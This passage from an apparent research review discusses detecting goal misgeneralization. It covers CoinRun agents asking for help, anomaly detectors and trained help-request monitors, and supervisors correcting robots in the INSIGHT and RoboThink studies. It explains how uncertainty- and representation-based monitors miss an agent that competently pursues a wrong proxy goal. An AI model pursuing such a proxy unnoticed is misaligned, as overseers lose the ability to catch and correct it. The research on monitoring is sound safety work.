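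In one set of tests, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. Five ways of measuring its uncertainty worked about equally well, and with each of them the agent got the coin more often than an agent without help. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. This makes sense if its goal was to go right. An agent that competently pursues that proxy has no doubt about what to do when it passes the coin, so its uncertainty shows where the proxy is hard to pursue rather than where it is wrong.

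Trinh and colleagues also used an anomaly detector, a program that compares the agent's current observations with those from training. It barely improved on the other methods when it used the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels. It did better with the agent's internal representation of the image, but only matched an agent that asked for help at random moments. Agents that asked when unsure did clearly worse than the random one. Random requests come throughout the level, so the expert sometimes takes over in time to steer the agent to the coin.

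To see how much better a method could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs to decide when to ask for help, using the test levels, which real developers couldn't train on. Both far outperformed every other method. The program that received the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was present, 6.1% of the time against 13.4%. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

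The maze-solving network with cheese channels seems to contradict this, but the cheese's position varied within a small area of its training mazes, so tracking the cheese was useful. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, could get every coin without detecting any of them. A monitor that relies on a system's own representations may therefore miss the feature that distinguishes the two goals, and this risk is greatest when the goals never diverged in training.

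More generally, this method relies on divergent cases looking unfamiliar. New wallpaper looks unfamiliar but is harmless, while moving the coin can make the goals diverge and hardly change the picture. Developers who don't know where the goals diverge can't tell which unfamiliar features matter, and a monitor that flags all of them will trigger constant requests for help.

### Help from a supervisor

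Asking for help has some theoretical support. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. Under standard assumptions, it performs nearly as well as the mentor and needs less help over time, even when some mistakes can't be undone. The result depends on the agent recognizing when a situation is unlike its earlier experience, which the CoinRun agent failed to do. The mentor also has to know the right action.

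Robots that can ask for help often misjudge when to ask. *INSIGHT* (2025) reports on detectors that predict when a robot needs help, tested in conditions like those they were trained in. A detector trained with strong supervision caught 78% of the cases where help was needed, and about 80% of its requests were justified. With weak supervision, it caught 19%. Simple thresholds on the robot's uncertainty caught about 80%, but roughly two in three requests were false alarms. These figures concern failures of skill, which a robot has some chance of noticing, whereas a competent robot with the wrong goal would give less warning.

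Instead of waiting for a request, a supervisor can check in regularly. In *RoboThink* (2026), the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 watches a robot and sends it corrections while a disturbance pushes its movements off course. The robot's success rate rose from 22% to 58% in scenes with changes such as new camera angles, lighting or layouts. In tests where something happened partway through the task, it rose from 4% to only 20%.

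With regular supervision, nobody needs to know in advance when the goals will diverge, because the supervisor also checks ordinary moments. But the supervisor must be able to recognize a divergent case and have enough time to watch. In one *RoboThink* test, the disturbance reversed direction partway through the task, and supervision raised the success rate from 9% to 71%. To make that work, the researchers added a sentence to the supervisor's instructions saying that the disturbance might change.
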